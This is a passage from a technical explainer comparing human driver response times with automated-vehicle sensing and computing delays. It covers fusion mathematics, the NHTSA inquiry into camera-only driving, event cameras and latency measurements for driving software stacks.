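The formula predicts average response times better than individual ones. Its correlation with the 36 individual response times was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30 percent of their variation. Waymo also tested it on four simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues had used, where it explained 62 percent of the variation between the studies' average response times. It predicted 0.94 seconds for the scenario that developed fastest, where drivers averaged 1.04 seconds, and 2.36 seconds for the slowest, where they averaged 3.16. Three of the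 four scenarios had longer ramp-up times than any event used to derive the formula, so some error is unsurprising. One of the averages also came from only eight drivers. Waymo uses the formula in a reference model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

If the formula also held for the pedestrian behind the van, the machine's advantage would shrink. Suppose she steps out so abruptly that r is close to zero. A driver looking the right way would respond in 0.63 seconds and stop from 50 km/h in 20.8 metres. The machine that responds in 0.5 seconds needs 19.0 metres, so the band in which only the machine would stop in time is less than 2 metres wide, compared with almost 14 metres for a 1.5-second driver. All 36 events were rear-end conflicts, however, so applying the 0.63-second figure to pedestrians is an extrapolation.

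### Braking, steering and waiting

A driver who responds quickly still has to decide what to do. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) had 64 people drive a simulator at 65 km/h on a British two-lane road. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car began to drift toward their lane and would hit them 5.15 seconds later if they did nothing. Each person experienced only one of three versions of the emergency, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

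In one version, the oncoming car crossed almost to the far edge of the participant's lane, leaving room toward the centre of the road, and 19 of 21 drivers escaped that way. In another, the car stayed near the centre line, and 20 of 21 drivers passed it on the shoulder side, mostly without braking. In the third, it headed down the middle of the participant's lane, and 19 of 22 drivers crashed. Drivers had the same amount of time and a way out in all three versions.

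The drivers in the third version could not tell whether the other car would continue across or return to its own lane. Many steered toward the shoulder and then steered back the other way. The three who escaped steered toward the centre without braking, and only one stayed on the road afterwards. Johnson and colleagues caution against calling that choice correct, because it would have caused a crash if the oncoming car had turned back. The simulator was fairly basic, with no motion and a single main screen, so the differences between the versions are more reliable than the exact crash rates.

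Drivers who respond quickly can still crash when time is short. In a simulator experiment by Lechner and Malaterre (1991), which Johnson and colleagues review, a car pulled out at a junction and stopped 2.0 to 2.8 seconds ahead of the participant. Drivers released the accelerator or began steering after about 0.8 seconds and braked after about 1 second, but 80 percent crashed.

Drivers tend to wait before braking in head-on conflicts. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, combined simulator data with recordings of real driving. When the oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers started braking about 1.0 second before impact on average. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they started braking 1.3 seconds before impact, so the extra second gave them only 0.3 seconds more braking. The drivers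 in Johnson's simulator took 3.5 to 4 seconds to brake or steer, which also left them 1.2 to 1.7 seconds before impact.

Such a response looks slow when measured from the moment the other vehicle crosses the line, but waiting gives the oncoming driver time to correct the mistake, which often happens. Muttart and colleagues found that in events where the oncoming driver did correct, later responses were associated with successful avoidance. An automated vehicle can compute its options sooner, but it still has to predict what the other driver will do, and an early swerve could put it in the path of a car returning to its lane. Early braking carries less of this risk because it lowers the speed of impact whichever way the other car goes.

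Drivers respond to turning vehicles more as they do in rear-end conflicts. *Driver response times to turn-in-path events* (Dinakar, Muttart and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers responded sooner when they had less time before contact. Age and gender made no significant difference. The National Academies list older age among the factors that slow perception, decisions and movement, so the age result may hold only for conflicts that are easy to see.

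### Biological limits and lapses

Some of the human delay is unavoidable. Nerve signals take a few hundredths of a second to travel from the brain to the foot, and the foot then takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to reach the brake, according to Green. Adding this movement to the 0.21 seconds in which Woods and colleagues' volunteers pressed a button gives a minimum of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. Drivers who were waiting for an alarm came close to this in one study that Savolainen and colleagues list, braking 0.55 seconds after it sounded. If the driver has to look somewhere else first, shifting attention there takes another 0.15 to 0.33 seconds, according to the National Academies.

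The average of 0.42 seconds that Markkula and colleagues measured after a glance away seems too short given this minimum. They suggest that drivers noticed the growing image at the edge of their vision and began to move a foot before their eyes were back on the road. The stress of an emergency may also speed up the response. Green notes on Visual Expert that high arousal speeds up large movements, such as stamping on a pedal, but makes fine control worse.

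A machine that responds in half a second is therefore at most a few tenths of a second faster than an attentive driver. Lapses in attention can cause much longer delays. A driver who looks away for 2 seconds at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without seeing the road ahead. If a hazard appears at the start of the glance and the driver brakes 0.42 seconds after looking back, the perception-response time is 2.4 seconds, more than four fifths of it spent looking away.

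Such glances were common in the rear-end emergencies that Markkula and colleagues studied. In 142 (54 percent) of the 264 events for which they could time the braking, the driver looked back only after looming had passed the 0.2 level. Of the full 357 crashes and near-crashes, they excluded 11 because the driver was still looking away at impact or closest approach, and 13 because the driver's eyes had been closed shortly before. These counts do not show how much a glance raises the risk of a crash, because they leave out the times when drivers looked away and nothing happened.

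In the 323 events that remained after the exclusions, 309 drivers braked and only 10 did nothing. Police reports had made it seem that many drivers in crashes never respond. Markkula and colleagues think that many of the drivers who seemed unresponsive in earlier statistics were looking away until the collision, while others braked too late or too gently to leave evidence.

Average response times can hide much of the harm from distraction, because a driver who notices a hazard late has already lost distance. In the SHRP 2 emergencies that Savolainen and colleagues analysed, drivers doing something else at the wheel responded in 1.33 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 seconds for the others, a difference of about 3 metres at 50 km/h. The distracted drivers also braked slightly harder, at 6.9 m/s² against 6.3 m/s². Both results fit the link with urgency, because a driver who notices a hazard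 late faces a more urgent situation and responds more strongly to it.

Drowsiness and alcohol affect drivers even when their eyes are open. The Federal Highway Administration lists fatigue and alcohol among the reasons response times vary. According to Markkula and colleagues, a drowsy driver accumulates evidence less effectively and so needs stronger looming before braking. An automated vehicle would avoid these lapses even if its computer were no faster than an attentive person.

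### Taking over from automation

Supervised automation brings back the human delay and can lengthen it. A person driving manually already has a foot near the brake and knows what the car is about to do, but someone supervising a Level 2 system may have neither advantage. Like Green's 1.5 seconds, Amaritei and colleagues' figure of up to 6 to 8 seconds for taking control without prior information is not a constant. In a 2019 meta-analysis of takeover experiments, McDonald and colleagues found that response timing depended strongly on how the situation developed, as it does in ordinary driving.

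Expecting the car to brake also delays the supervisor's response. A supervisor who believes the car will brake for an obstacle has no sign of a problem until the car fails to start braking when it should. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², has to start 32 metres before a stationary vehicle. If the supervisor brakes 1.5 seconds after that point, 11.3 metres remain, slightly less than the 12.1 metres needed to stop at 8 m/s², and the car hits the vehicle at 12 km/h. If the response takes 3 seconds, the car hits it at 50 km/h. A person driving without assistance could have stopped gently by starting to brake at 32 metres.

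In experiments by Victor and colleagues (2018) and Pipkorn and colleagues (2021), some drivers of partially automated cars failed to intervene and hit an object in front of them, even though their eyes were on the road and their hands on the wheel. Systems that check only gaze or grip would have classified these drivers as attentive. A warning can help a driver whose attention has drifted, but only if the software detects its own failure.

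People also intervene when they should not. Becker and colleagues (2022) tested drivers in a simulator while an automated car braked hard for a vehicle that cut in. Between 16 and 26 percent of them took over during the manoeuvre, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In another simulator experiment, Karakaya and Bengler (2021) found that more than half of drivers stepped in while the automated system was steering and braking to bring the car to a safe state. These shares may differ on real roads, because people do not always behave the same way in simulators.

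## Sensors and sensor fusion

The cameras, radar and lidar on an automated vehicle cover every direction at once, so the vehicle has no equivalent of a driver's two-second glance away from the road. But each type of sensor measures only some of what the planner needs, and software has to infer the rest. Combining sensors can speed up that inference, because one sensor may directly measure something that the software could infer from another only after several readings. It can also add delay, because the software has to wait for measurements from different sensors before combining them.

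### What each sensor measures

Waymo's current robotaxi uses all three types, with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars whose overlapping views reach up to 500 metres in every direction (Waymo, 2024). In the table, the sampling intervals for cameras and lidar are those of the Sony Honda computer, and the other two intervals are typical values.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Software must infer | Sampling interval | What defeats it |
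|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Distance, speed, type of object | 33 ms | Glare, darkness, fog, a dirty or wet lens |
| Lidar | Distance and direction of each reflecting point | Type of object and, in most designs, speed | 50 ms | Fog, heavy rain, spray, very reflective signs |
| Radar | Distance, closing speed, rough direction | Shape, type of object, sideways speed | 50–100 ms | Clutter, stray reflections, stationary objects |
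| Vehicle-state signals | Wheel speeds, acceleration, rotation rate, steering angle | The car's true speed and path | 10 ms or less | Wheel slip, slow drift in the sensors |

Cameras are the only sensors that record colour, so only they can detect the colour of a traffic light. A single camera is poor at measuring distance. If software estimated distance from height alone and mistook a 1.2-metre child for a 1.7-metre adult, it would place the child 35 metres away instead of 25. Two cameras mounted side by side avoid this mistake because the distance can be calculated from the object's shift between their images. The distance is R = fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. Because s shrinks with distance, a given error in s causes an error in R that grows with R². With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 2,000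 pixels, a quarter-pixel error in s causes an error of 0.26 metres at 25 metres and 4.2 metres at 100 metres.

Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera sensor. With the same field of view, it would resolve a given detail at about 1.5 times the distance an 8-megapixel sensor could. Waymo has used some of the extra resolution to cover the vehicle's surroundings with fewer than half as many cameras as before.

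A lidar measures distance by emitting laser pulses and timing their return. Light takes 167 nanoseconds to travel 25 metres and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Schoettle gives a typical angular resolution of 0.1 degrees, which puts neighbouring points 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres. At that spacing, a pedestrian half a metre wide would return about three points on each scan line. Droplets in the air scatter the pulses. Waymo says it redesigned its lidar partly to penetrate heavy spray on freeways and to avoid distorted measurements near highly reflective signs.

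Radio waves pass through fog and rain much more easily than light does, but radar measures direction poorly. Schoettle puts its resolution at 0.5 to 5 degrees. At 25 metres, 5 degrees spans 2.2 metres, so the echo of a pedestrian beside a parked van can merge with the van's much stronger echo. Radar also can't use speed alone to distinguish a stopped car from guard rails, overhead signs and manhole covers, because they all approach at the automated vehicle's own speed. Designers of early driver-assistance radars often had the software ignore stationary echoes so that the car wouldn't brake for every metal sign. Imaging radar, which Waymo uses, measures direction more finely and can better separate a stopped car from a sign above it.

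Sensing further at night may matter more than computing faster. Schoettle estimates that a driver with low-beam headlights can detect a pedestrian or an object in the road at up to about 75 metres, compared with at least 1,000 metres in daylight. Darkness doesn't affect lidar. Schoettle puts its range at about 200 metres, and Waymo (2020) claimed more than 300 metres for its previous-generation lidar. A car at 100 km/h covers 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and 200 metres in 7.2. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 89.9 metres to stop from that speed, so even an attentive driver may see the obstacle too late. A lidar with a 200-metre range could pick up the first points from the obstacle 4.5 seconds before the driver could see it, although a few distant points may not be enough to identify it. In daylight, human eyes have the longer range, and their resolution of about 0.02 degrees is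 five times finer than the lidar's.

### Weighting two measurements

Suppose the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. A radar measures her distance with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2 metres, but her direction only to within 2 degrees, which is 0.87 metres sideways. A camera measures her direction to within 0.1 degrees, or 0.04 metres, but her distance only to within 1.5 metres. The best weighted combination of two independent, unbiased estimates x₁ and x₂ gives each a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

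x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance σ² of the result follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

For distance, the radar's weight is 25 and the camera's is 0.44, so the radar contributes 98 percent of the result. If the radar measures 25 metres and the camera 27, the combined distance is 25.03 metres. The error falls only from 0.200 metres for the radar alone to 0.198. The camera dominates the estimate of sideways position in the same way.

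The improvement comes from combining the radar's accurate distance with the camera's accurate direction. Together, the sensors locate the pedestrian to within a patch about 0.2 metres long and 0.04 metres wide, which is a twentieth of the radar's area alone and about an eighth of the camera's. Adding a second, identical radar instead of the camera would only halve the radar's area. Taking a plain average of the two sensors' distances would raise the distance error to 0.76 metres, nearly four times that of the radar alone.

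The formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If they were, combining two equally accurate cameras would reduce the error by 29 percent compared with using one, but if fog blurred both images and the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the reduction would be only 5 percent. The software must also match each measurement to the right object. If it combined the van's distance with the pedestrian's direction, it would calculate a precise position where neither of them was.

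### Measuring speed in one scan

To estimate how fast an object is approaching, a camera system can subtract one distance from the next and divide by the time between them. Suppose each distance has an independent error of 0.5 metres and the images are 0.1 seconds apart. The error in the closing speed is then

√2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 7.1 m/s

or 25 km/h, which is half the speed of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Taking more images in the same tenth of a second hardly helps. Four images at 30 frames per second reduce the error to 6.7 m/s. Waiting longer helps much more: a straight line fitted to distances taken every tenth of a second gives an error of 1.2 m/s after half a second and 0.5 m/s after a full second.

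Radar avoids this wait because the Doppler effect raises the frequency of echoes from approaching objects. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres for a typical car radar. At 50 km/h, the shift is about 7,100 hertz. A radar that collects echoes for T seconds can separate speeds that differ by λ/(2T), so a single 20-millisecond scan can distinguish speeds 0.1 m/s apart. If the planner can't trigger braking without a reliable speed, radar may save half a second or more.

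This calculation makes cameras look somewhat worse than they are. Some of a camera's distance errors stay the same from one image to the next and partly cancel out when the software subtracts one distance from the next. Software can also estimate the time to collision from the growth of the image, as drivers do, without calculating a distance.

Doppler radar measures only motion toward or away from the sensor. If the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side, and walks straight across the road at 1.5 m/s, her walking adds only 0.18 m/s to the closing speed. Her crossing speed has to be calculated from the change in her direction from the sensor. Over a tenth of a second, the camera in the earlier example can measure that speed to within 0.6 m/s, while the radar's error would be 12 m/s. A camera is therefore better than radar at detecting whether someone is walking into the road,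 although radar is better at measuring the braking of a car ahead.

### Predicting and updating

Fusion software also uses earlier measurements, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter alternates between predicting where an object should be and correcting the prediction when a new measurement arrives.

Suppose the last estimate put the pedestrian 25.0 metres ahead with an error of 0.4 metres, and the car is closing at 13.9 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts a distance of 23.6 metres. She or the car may have changed speed in the meantime, so the filter allows a further 0.3 metres of error, which makes the predicted error √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 metres. A sensor then measures 23.2 metres, also with an error of 0.5. The filter calculates a gain

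K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. Here K is 0.5, so the new estimate lies halfway between the two:

23.6 + 0.5 × (23.2 − 23.6) = 23.4 metres

The updated estimate has variance (1 − K)P, which gives an error of 0.35 metres. The update is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction in place of one sensor. A full filter uses matrices to track position and speed together, so each new position measurement also improves the speed estimate. It can process measurements from different sensors as they arrive.

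The filter reduces noise but responds late to sudden changes. In a simple version with a fixed gain of 0.5 and ten updates a second, the estimate needs four updates to cover 90 percent of a sudden jump. With a gain of 0.2, it needs eleven, which takes more than a second. Engineers control this delay by choosing how much unexpected movement the filter allows for. If it allows for very little, it will be slow to register that a pedestrian who was standing still has stepped off the kerb.

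The filter also has to separate the car's motion from that of other objects. If the radar measures a closing speed of 13.9 m/s to a parked van and vehicle-state signals show that the car is travelling at 13.9 m/s, the van must be stationary. Directions need a similar correction. As the car approaches, a van 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side drifts outward across the camera's view at 3.8 degrees per second. The pedestrian who steps out beside it is on course to meet the car, so her walking nearly cancels the effect of the car's approach and she drifts outward at only 0.4 degrees per second.

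Small errors in measuring the car's own motion can make its surroundings appear to move. If a sensor misreads the car's rotation by 1 degree per second, a stationary object 50 metres away appears to move sideways at 0.9 m/s, more than half walking pace. Wheel-speed sensors become less reliable during hard braking, when the tyres slip and the wheels turn too slowly to match the car's speed. The software then has to rely more on the accelerometers.

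### Raw data, features or objects

Engineers can combine sensor data before object detection, during it, or after each sensor's software has produced its own list of objects. Saito and colleagues describe combining these lists as the standard starting point. With this approach, different suppliers can develop the parts separately, and the fusion software can correct for timing differences using each list's timestamp.

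However, sensors that produce separate object lists discard weak evidence too early. Suppose each sensor reports an object only if its signal is four times as strong as the noise, to keep false detections rare. A pedestrian in dark clothing who produces a signal three times as strong as the noise in both the camera and the lidar will appear on neither list. Adding the two signals before applying the threshold gives a signal 3√2, or about 4.2, times as strong as the combined noise, which is enough to detect the pedestrian. If she is walking closer and her signal is growing, combining the raw data detects her earlier.

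Raw data is harder to handle. The software must match each laser point to exactly the right pixel, and a slightly misaligned bracket can spoil the match. The volume is also large. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, cite up to 11 terabytes an hour for driverless cars, or about 3 gigabytes a second.

The Sony Honda computer combines learned features, the patterns that a neural network extracts before it identifies objects. Combining features can keep faint evidence while reducing the amount of data. But it can't start until the network has processed each camera's image, and the timing requirements are stricter than for object lists. Saito and colleagues had to trigger the cameras and the lidar so that the middle of each exposure coincided with the middle of a scan. When they ran the system without this synchronization, timing errors built up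 from step to step until some software overran its 100-millisecond cycle.

### Delays that fusion adds

An earlier version of the Sony Honda system waited at a fixed point in each cycle for every detector to finish. If one result arrived slightly late, the combined picture was delayed until the next cycle, adding 100 milliseconds. Saito and colleagues removed this wait by treating one chain of software as the main path. They label its data with the front camera's exposure time and combine data with the same label as soon as it arrives. Results from less important detectors, such as the one for road signs, join later.

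These later results describe a slightly different moment, so the software has to move each object to where it would have been at the camera's exposure. Without this correction, two measurements of the distance to a stationary object, taken 50 milliseconds apart, would differ by 0.7 metres if the car were approaching it at 50 km/h. The Sony Honda software assumes that objects keep a constant speed over the interval, which is fairly safe over such short times. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² is only 4 centimetres from its predicted position after a tenth of a second.

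One sensor can also detect an object when another does not. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect the pedestrian in 90 percent of scans and produce a false detection in 1 percent, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting a detection | Pedestrian detected, per scan | False detections at 20 scans a second |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | One every 5 seconds |
| Either sensor | 99% | One every 2.5 seconds |
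| Both sensors | 81% | One every 8 minutes |

Accepting either sensor's report gives the earliest detection but twice as many false detections. Requiring both reports makes false detections rare, but the car then misses the pedestrian in nearly a fifth of scans. None of these rates would be acceptable if the car braked at every detection.

Designers therefore often require several detections before they confirm a track, which is the software's record of one object over time. If a random false detection has a 1 percent chance per scan, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. The rule also delays confirmation. At 20 scans per second, the third detection comes at least 0.1 seconds after the first, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. A sensor that detects the pedestrian in 90 percent of scans will do so three times in a row only 73 percent of the time, so confirmation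 takes longer in about a quarter of cases. If the rule is any three detections out of four scans, 95 percent of tracks are confirmed within 0.15 seconds.

The Sony Honda computer's 296 milliseconds cover only one exposure. Waiting for further exposures would add to that, as would the time the planner needs to decide to brake for the tracked object. According to Gehrig and Scaramuzza, when a road user is partly hidden or poorly lit, the limited frame rate can prolong decisions by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Delays can be much longer if the software repeatedly reclassifies an object and discards the object's movement history each time, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

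Fusion can still save time overall. A radar that measures closing speed in its first scan and needs two more scans to confirm the track takes 0.1 seconds from first detection. The camera in the earlier example needed half a second just to measure speed to within 1.2 m/s. The saving is smaller when the decision depends on something the radar can't measure, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb is facing the road.

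### Camera-only driving

Tesla stopped relying on radar in mid-2021 and now uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. The usual argument is that people drive mainly by sight, so cameras should be sufficient if the software is good enough. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that conflicting sensor readings confuse the software and that this is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that a Chinese motoring channel labels as AI-generated, summarises this position. It adds that Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it made the combined signal noisier.

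The weighting formula shows when Musk's objection holds. An additional sensor can't make the estimate worse on average if the software uses each sensor's true error and matches the measurements correctly. The wrong weights can make it worse, as happened with the plain average of radar and camera distances. False activations can also occur if the software gives too much weight to a radar detection that wrongly identifies an overhead sign as an obstacle. Removing the radar prevents these false activations, but it also removes the only direct measurement of closing speed and a sensor that works in fog.

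The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating how Tesla's supervised driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs when conditions such as glare or airborne dust impair the car's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in such conditions with FSD in use, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped in those crashes, since glare doesn't affect it and it directly measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, although a stopped vehicle would have been harder to pick out. The trade publication Electrek reports that Tesla's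 engineers had advised the company to keep radar because conditions around the car can interfere with cameras.

This is weaker evidence against camera-only driving than it may appear. NHTSA did not compare cars with and without radar, and nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, especially as the agency suspects under-reporting. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, and Tesla might be able to fix this in software. Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

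NHTSA has not yet settled the question. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for test results on photon counting and for the sensors' range in fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of using vision alone.

A camera-only car can also compensate by slowing down. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres on a poor wet road, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 3.7 m/s² can stop within that distance from 63 km/h. But it first has to recognise that visibility is poor, and NHTSA is questioning that step. In a supervised car, the driver may notice the fog even if the software doesn't. Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin in September 2026, lacks this safeguard. It has no permanently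 attached steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Waymo argues for using several sensor types because lidar and radar provide a backup when a camera's view is limited. It also uses short-range lidars to add accurate distances to camera images near pedestrians and opening car doors. The backup only works if the sensors fail at different times, and Schoettle notes that dirt, snow or ice on the vehicle can interfere with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo fits cleaning systems to keep its cameras clear. Cost is no longer as strong an argument for using cameras alone as it once was. Waymo reports that lidar prices have fallen sharply over the past five years, and consumer cars increasingly carry lidar.

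### Event cameras and neuromorphic sensors

Event cameras could shorten the wait between images. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount. According to *EPCNet*, a study that combines an event camera with an ordinary one, the signal can leave the sensor in less than a millisecond. Event cameras also work better in scenes with both very bright and dark areas. The *Analytical Review of Event-Based Camera Depth Estimation Methods and Systems* reports a dynamic range of 120 decibels for event cameras, a ratio of a million to one between the brightest and darkest measurable light, compared with 60 decibels, or a thousand to one, for ordinary cameras.

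An event camera produces almost no output when nothing in its view changes, so Gehrig and Scaramuzza paired one with an ordinary camera that takes 20 images a second. One neural network processes each image, and a second updates the detections with every event that arrives before the next image. On recordings from real driving, an image-only detector that assumed objects stayed still lost 10.8 points of accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, over the 50 milliseconds between images. Assuming that objects kept moving in a straight line reduced the loss to 6.4 points. With events, accuracy rose slightly over the same interval. The paired cameras matched the latency of a camera taking 5,000 images a second while producing about as much data as one taking 45.

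An event camera saves little time over an ordinary camera running at 30 images a second. Even if it eliminated the whole 33-millisecond gap between images, a car travelling at 50 km/h would respond only about half a metre sooner. The benefit could be larger when the software would otherwise need several images to be sure of a detection. *Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras* reports that event cameras performed worse than expected in robotics, and tests their limits with markers on a spinning disk.

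Other researchers are working on sensors and circuits that imitate parts of the eye and brain, an approach called neuromorphic engineering. Brown University (2026) reports a system that pairs an event camera with a network of simulated nerve cells to reconstruct moving objects behind fog or in cloudy water. In the laboratory, its images were up to 96 percent similar to the hidden targets. *Artificial eyes could bring human-like sight to self-driving cars, robots* (Tkacik, 2026) describes light-sensitive components that adapt from bright to dark in seconds. That would still be slow for a car entering a tunnel at 50 km/h, because the car travels about 14 metres every second.

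Another neuromorphic project led to press reports that people respond faster than machines. The Star's *Chinese scientists help create a ‘machine eye’* (2026) says that an automated vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to respond to a hazard and the human brain takes 0.15. The story is based on the journal paper *Ultrafast visual perception beyond human capabilities enabled by motion analysis using synaptic transistors*, by Wang, Zhao, Pu and colleagues. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) summarises the paper for the publisher. The researchers built an array of transistors that responds to changes in brightness within 100 microseconds and marks the parts of an image where something is moving. Conventional software then calculates the motion in those parts only, making this step about four times as fast as existing methods.

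The figure of 0.15 seconds can't be a driver's response time. Volunteers in the button test by Woods and colleagues took 0.21 seconds to press a button already under their finger, and the quickest response in Waymo's formula for drivers is 0.63 seconds. At most, 0.15 seconds covers the brain's processing of an image, while the half-second for the vehicle covers a full response. The Star also says the vehicle would travel another 13 metres because of its slower response, but at 80 km/h a 0.35-second difference adds 7.8 metres.

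A 2019 press release from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, *Radar sensor module to bring added safety to autonomous driving*, gives the same half-second for automated vehicles but compares it with the 1.6 seconds a driver takes to press the brake. The combined camera and radar module it announces is meant to react in under 10 milliseconds. A camera taking 30 images a second produces one only about every 33 milliseconds, so the figure probably covers processing alone.

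The neuromorphic sensor may still be useful. According to The Star, it saved about 0.2 seconds in real-world tests, or 4.4 metres at 80 km/h. A fourfold speed-up would save that much only if the original motion calculation took about 0.27 seconds. The Sony Honda computer takes only 0.296 seconds to go from exposure to plan, so the same sensor would probably save it much less time.

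## Computing delay

How much time a faster sensor saves depends on what the computer does with its data. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, studied two driving systems whose code is public, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. They split a vehicle's reaction time into a sum:

reaction time = t(sensor) + t(module) + t(stall)

Computing delay runs from the moment the hazard occurs to the driving decision, and it has three parts. The first is the wait for the next sensor frame (a camera image or lidar scan). The second is the time the perception, prediction and planning programs spend computing. The third is the time a frame's data sits idle, usually because the computer is still busy with earlier work. Liu and colleagues, like earlier researchers, use "end-to-end latency" for only the last two parts, so published figures often omit the wait for the next frame.

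### A worked example

Suppose a lidar delivers 10 scans a second and processing each scan takes 150 milliseconds. After a pedestrian steps out, the next scan comes within 100 milliseconds. If several programs share the processing and none needs more than 100 milliseconds per scan, they can work on successive scans in parallel, like stations on an assembly line. Scans then don't have to wait to be processed, and the reaction time is between 150 and 250 milliseconds, with an average of 200.

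If one program instead does all the work and can handle only one scan at a time, it processes the scan taken at 0 milliseconds until 150, then the scan taken at 100 until 300. A new scan arrives at 300, so the program processes that one and skips the scan from 200. A pedestrian who steps out just after the scan at 100 first appears in the skipped scan. The program finds her in the next scan and finishes at 450, 350 milliseconds after she stepped out. Of that time, 100 milliseconds are spent waiting for the first scan that shows her, 100 are added by skipping it, and 150 are processing. The average reaction time rises to 250 milliseconds. In the worst case of 350 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 4.9 metres.

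Skipping scans is still better than processing them all in order, which would make each scan wait 50 milliseconds longer than the one before. By the twentieth scan, the car would be acting on information more than a second old.

Apollo's designers prevented such a backlog by running the fusion software only 10 times a second. That rate suits the lidar and a planner that needs about 100 milliseconds. According to Liu and colleagues, it slows the response to objects that only the cameras detect, because camera images arrive two or three times as often and have to wait for the next fusion run. Track confirmation adds whole frames of delay to any of these totals.

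### Tail latency in crowded scenes

Liu and colleagues ran Apollo and Autoware on a computer connected to a driving simulator. Apollo's computing delay averaged 74 milliseconds and reached 203, while Autoware's averaged 102 and reached 210. If a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop just short of a pedestrian with Apollo's average delay, the worst delay would make it start braking 1.8 metres later and hit the pedestrian at 19 km/h.

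The slowest computing cycles matter more than the average delay when a car's usual delay is short enough for nearly every hazard, because most of its delay-related collisions will then happen in slow cycles. If slow cycles occurred at random, a 1-in-100 delay would coincide with only one hazard in a hundred. In practice they tend to coincide with hazards more often, because crowded streets produce both more hazards and more computation.

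The neural networks that detect objects add little to this effect, since they perform much the same calculations on every image. Prediction and planning software has more to do as the number of road users grows. Liu and colleagues estimate the prediction time as

T = c + a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, each a is the time needed for one of them, and c is a fixed overhead. Heavy traffic multiplied the running times of prediction and planning by about 1.5 and 1.8. The detection software also passes on its results only after it has processed every object, so the pedestrian's data has to wait for that of each parked car in the picture.

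Competition for hardware makes the longest delays even longer. Copying data to the graphics processor took about half a millisecond on average but up to 19 milliseconds. The chance of a delay grows with the number of programs in the chain. If each of ten programs is slow in 1 percent of cycles, independently of the others, at least one is slow in almost 10 percent of cycles.

Liu and colleagues measured how much delay different situations allow by holding back the car's commands in the simulator until it crashed. When following 10 metres behind a vehicle that braked suddenly, the car could tolerate a delay of 622 milliseconds at 20 km/h and 411 milliseconds at 35 km/h. When a pedestrian emerged from behind parked vehicles 3.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h, the limit was 160 milliseconds. Apollo stays within that limit on average but exceeds it in the worst case.

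Tail delays can be much longer on a real vehicle. Liu and colleagues cite a commercial low-speed vehicle with an average delay of 164 milliseconds and a tail delay of 740 milliseconds. At 20 km/h, it could avoid an obstacle 5 metres away with the average delay but needed 8.3 metres with the tail delay.

### Published delays

Amaritei and colleagues (2025) measured a delay of 277 milliseconds for a student racing team's entire software, but reported only the total. Many recent research systems do far more with a single large neural network. A vision-language-action model processes camera images, generates a short text about the scene and the intended manoeuvre, and then produces a trajectory.

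*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) timed one such model, Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion adjustable parameters. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 717 milliseconds. Processing the images and loading the results into the language model took 252 milliseconds, writing about 16 tokens (words or parts of words) took 272, and generating the trajectory took 193. On a Jetson Thor, a compact computer designed for robots, the same model took 3.8 seconds.

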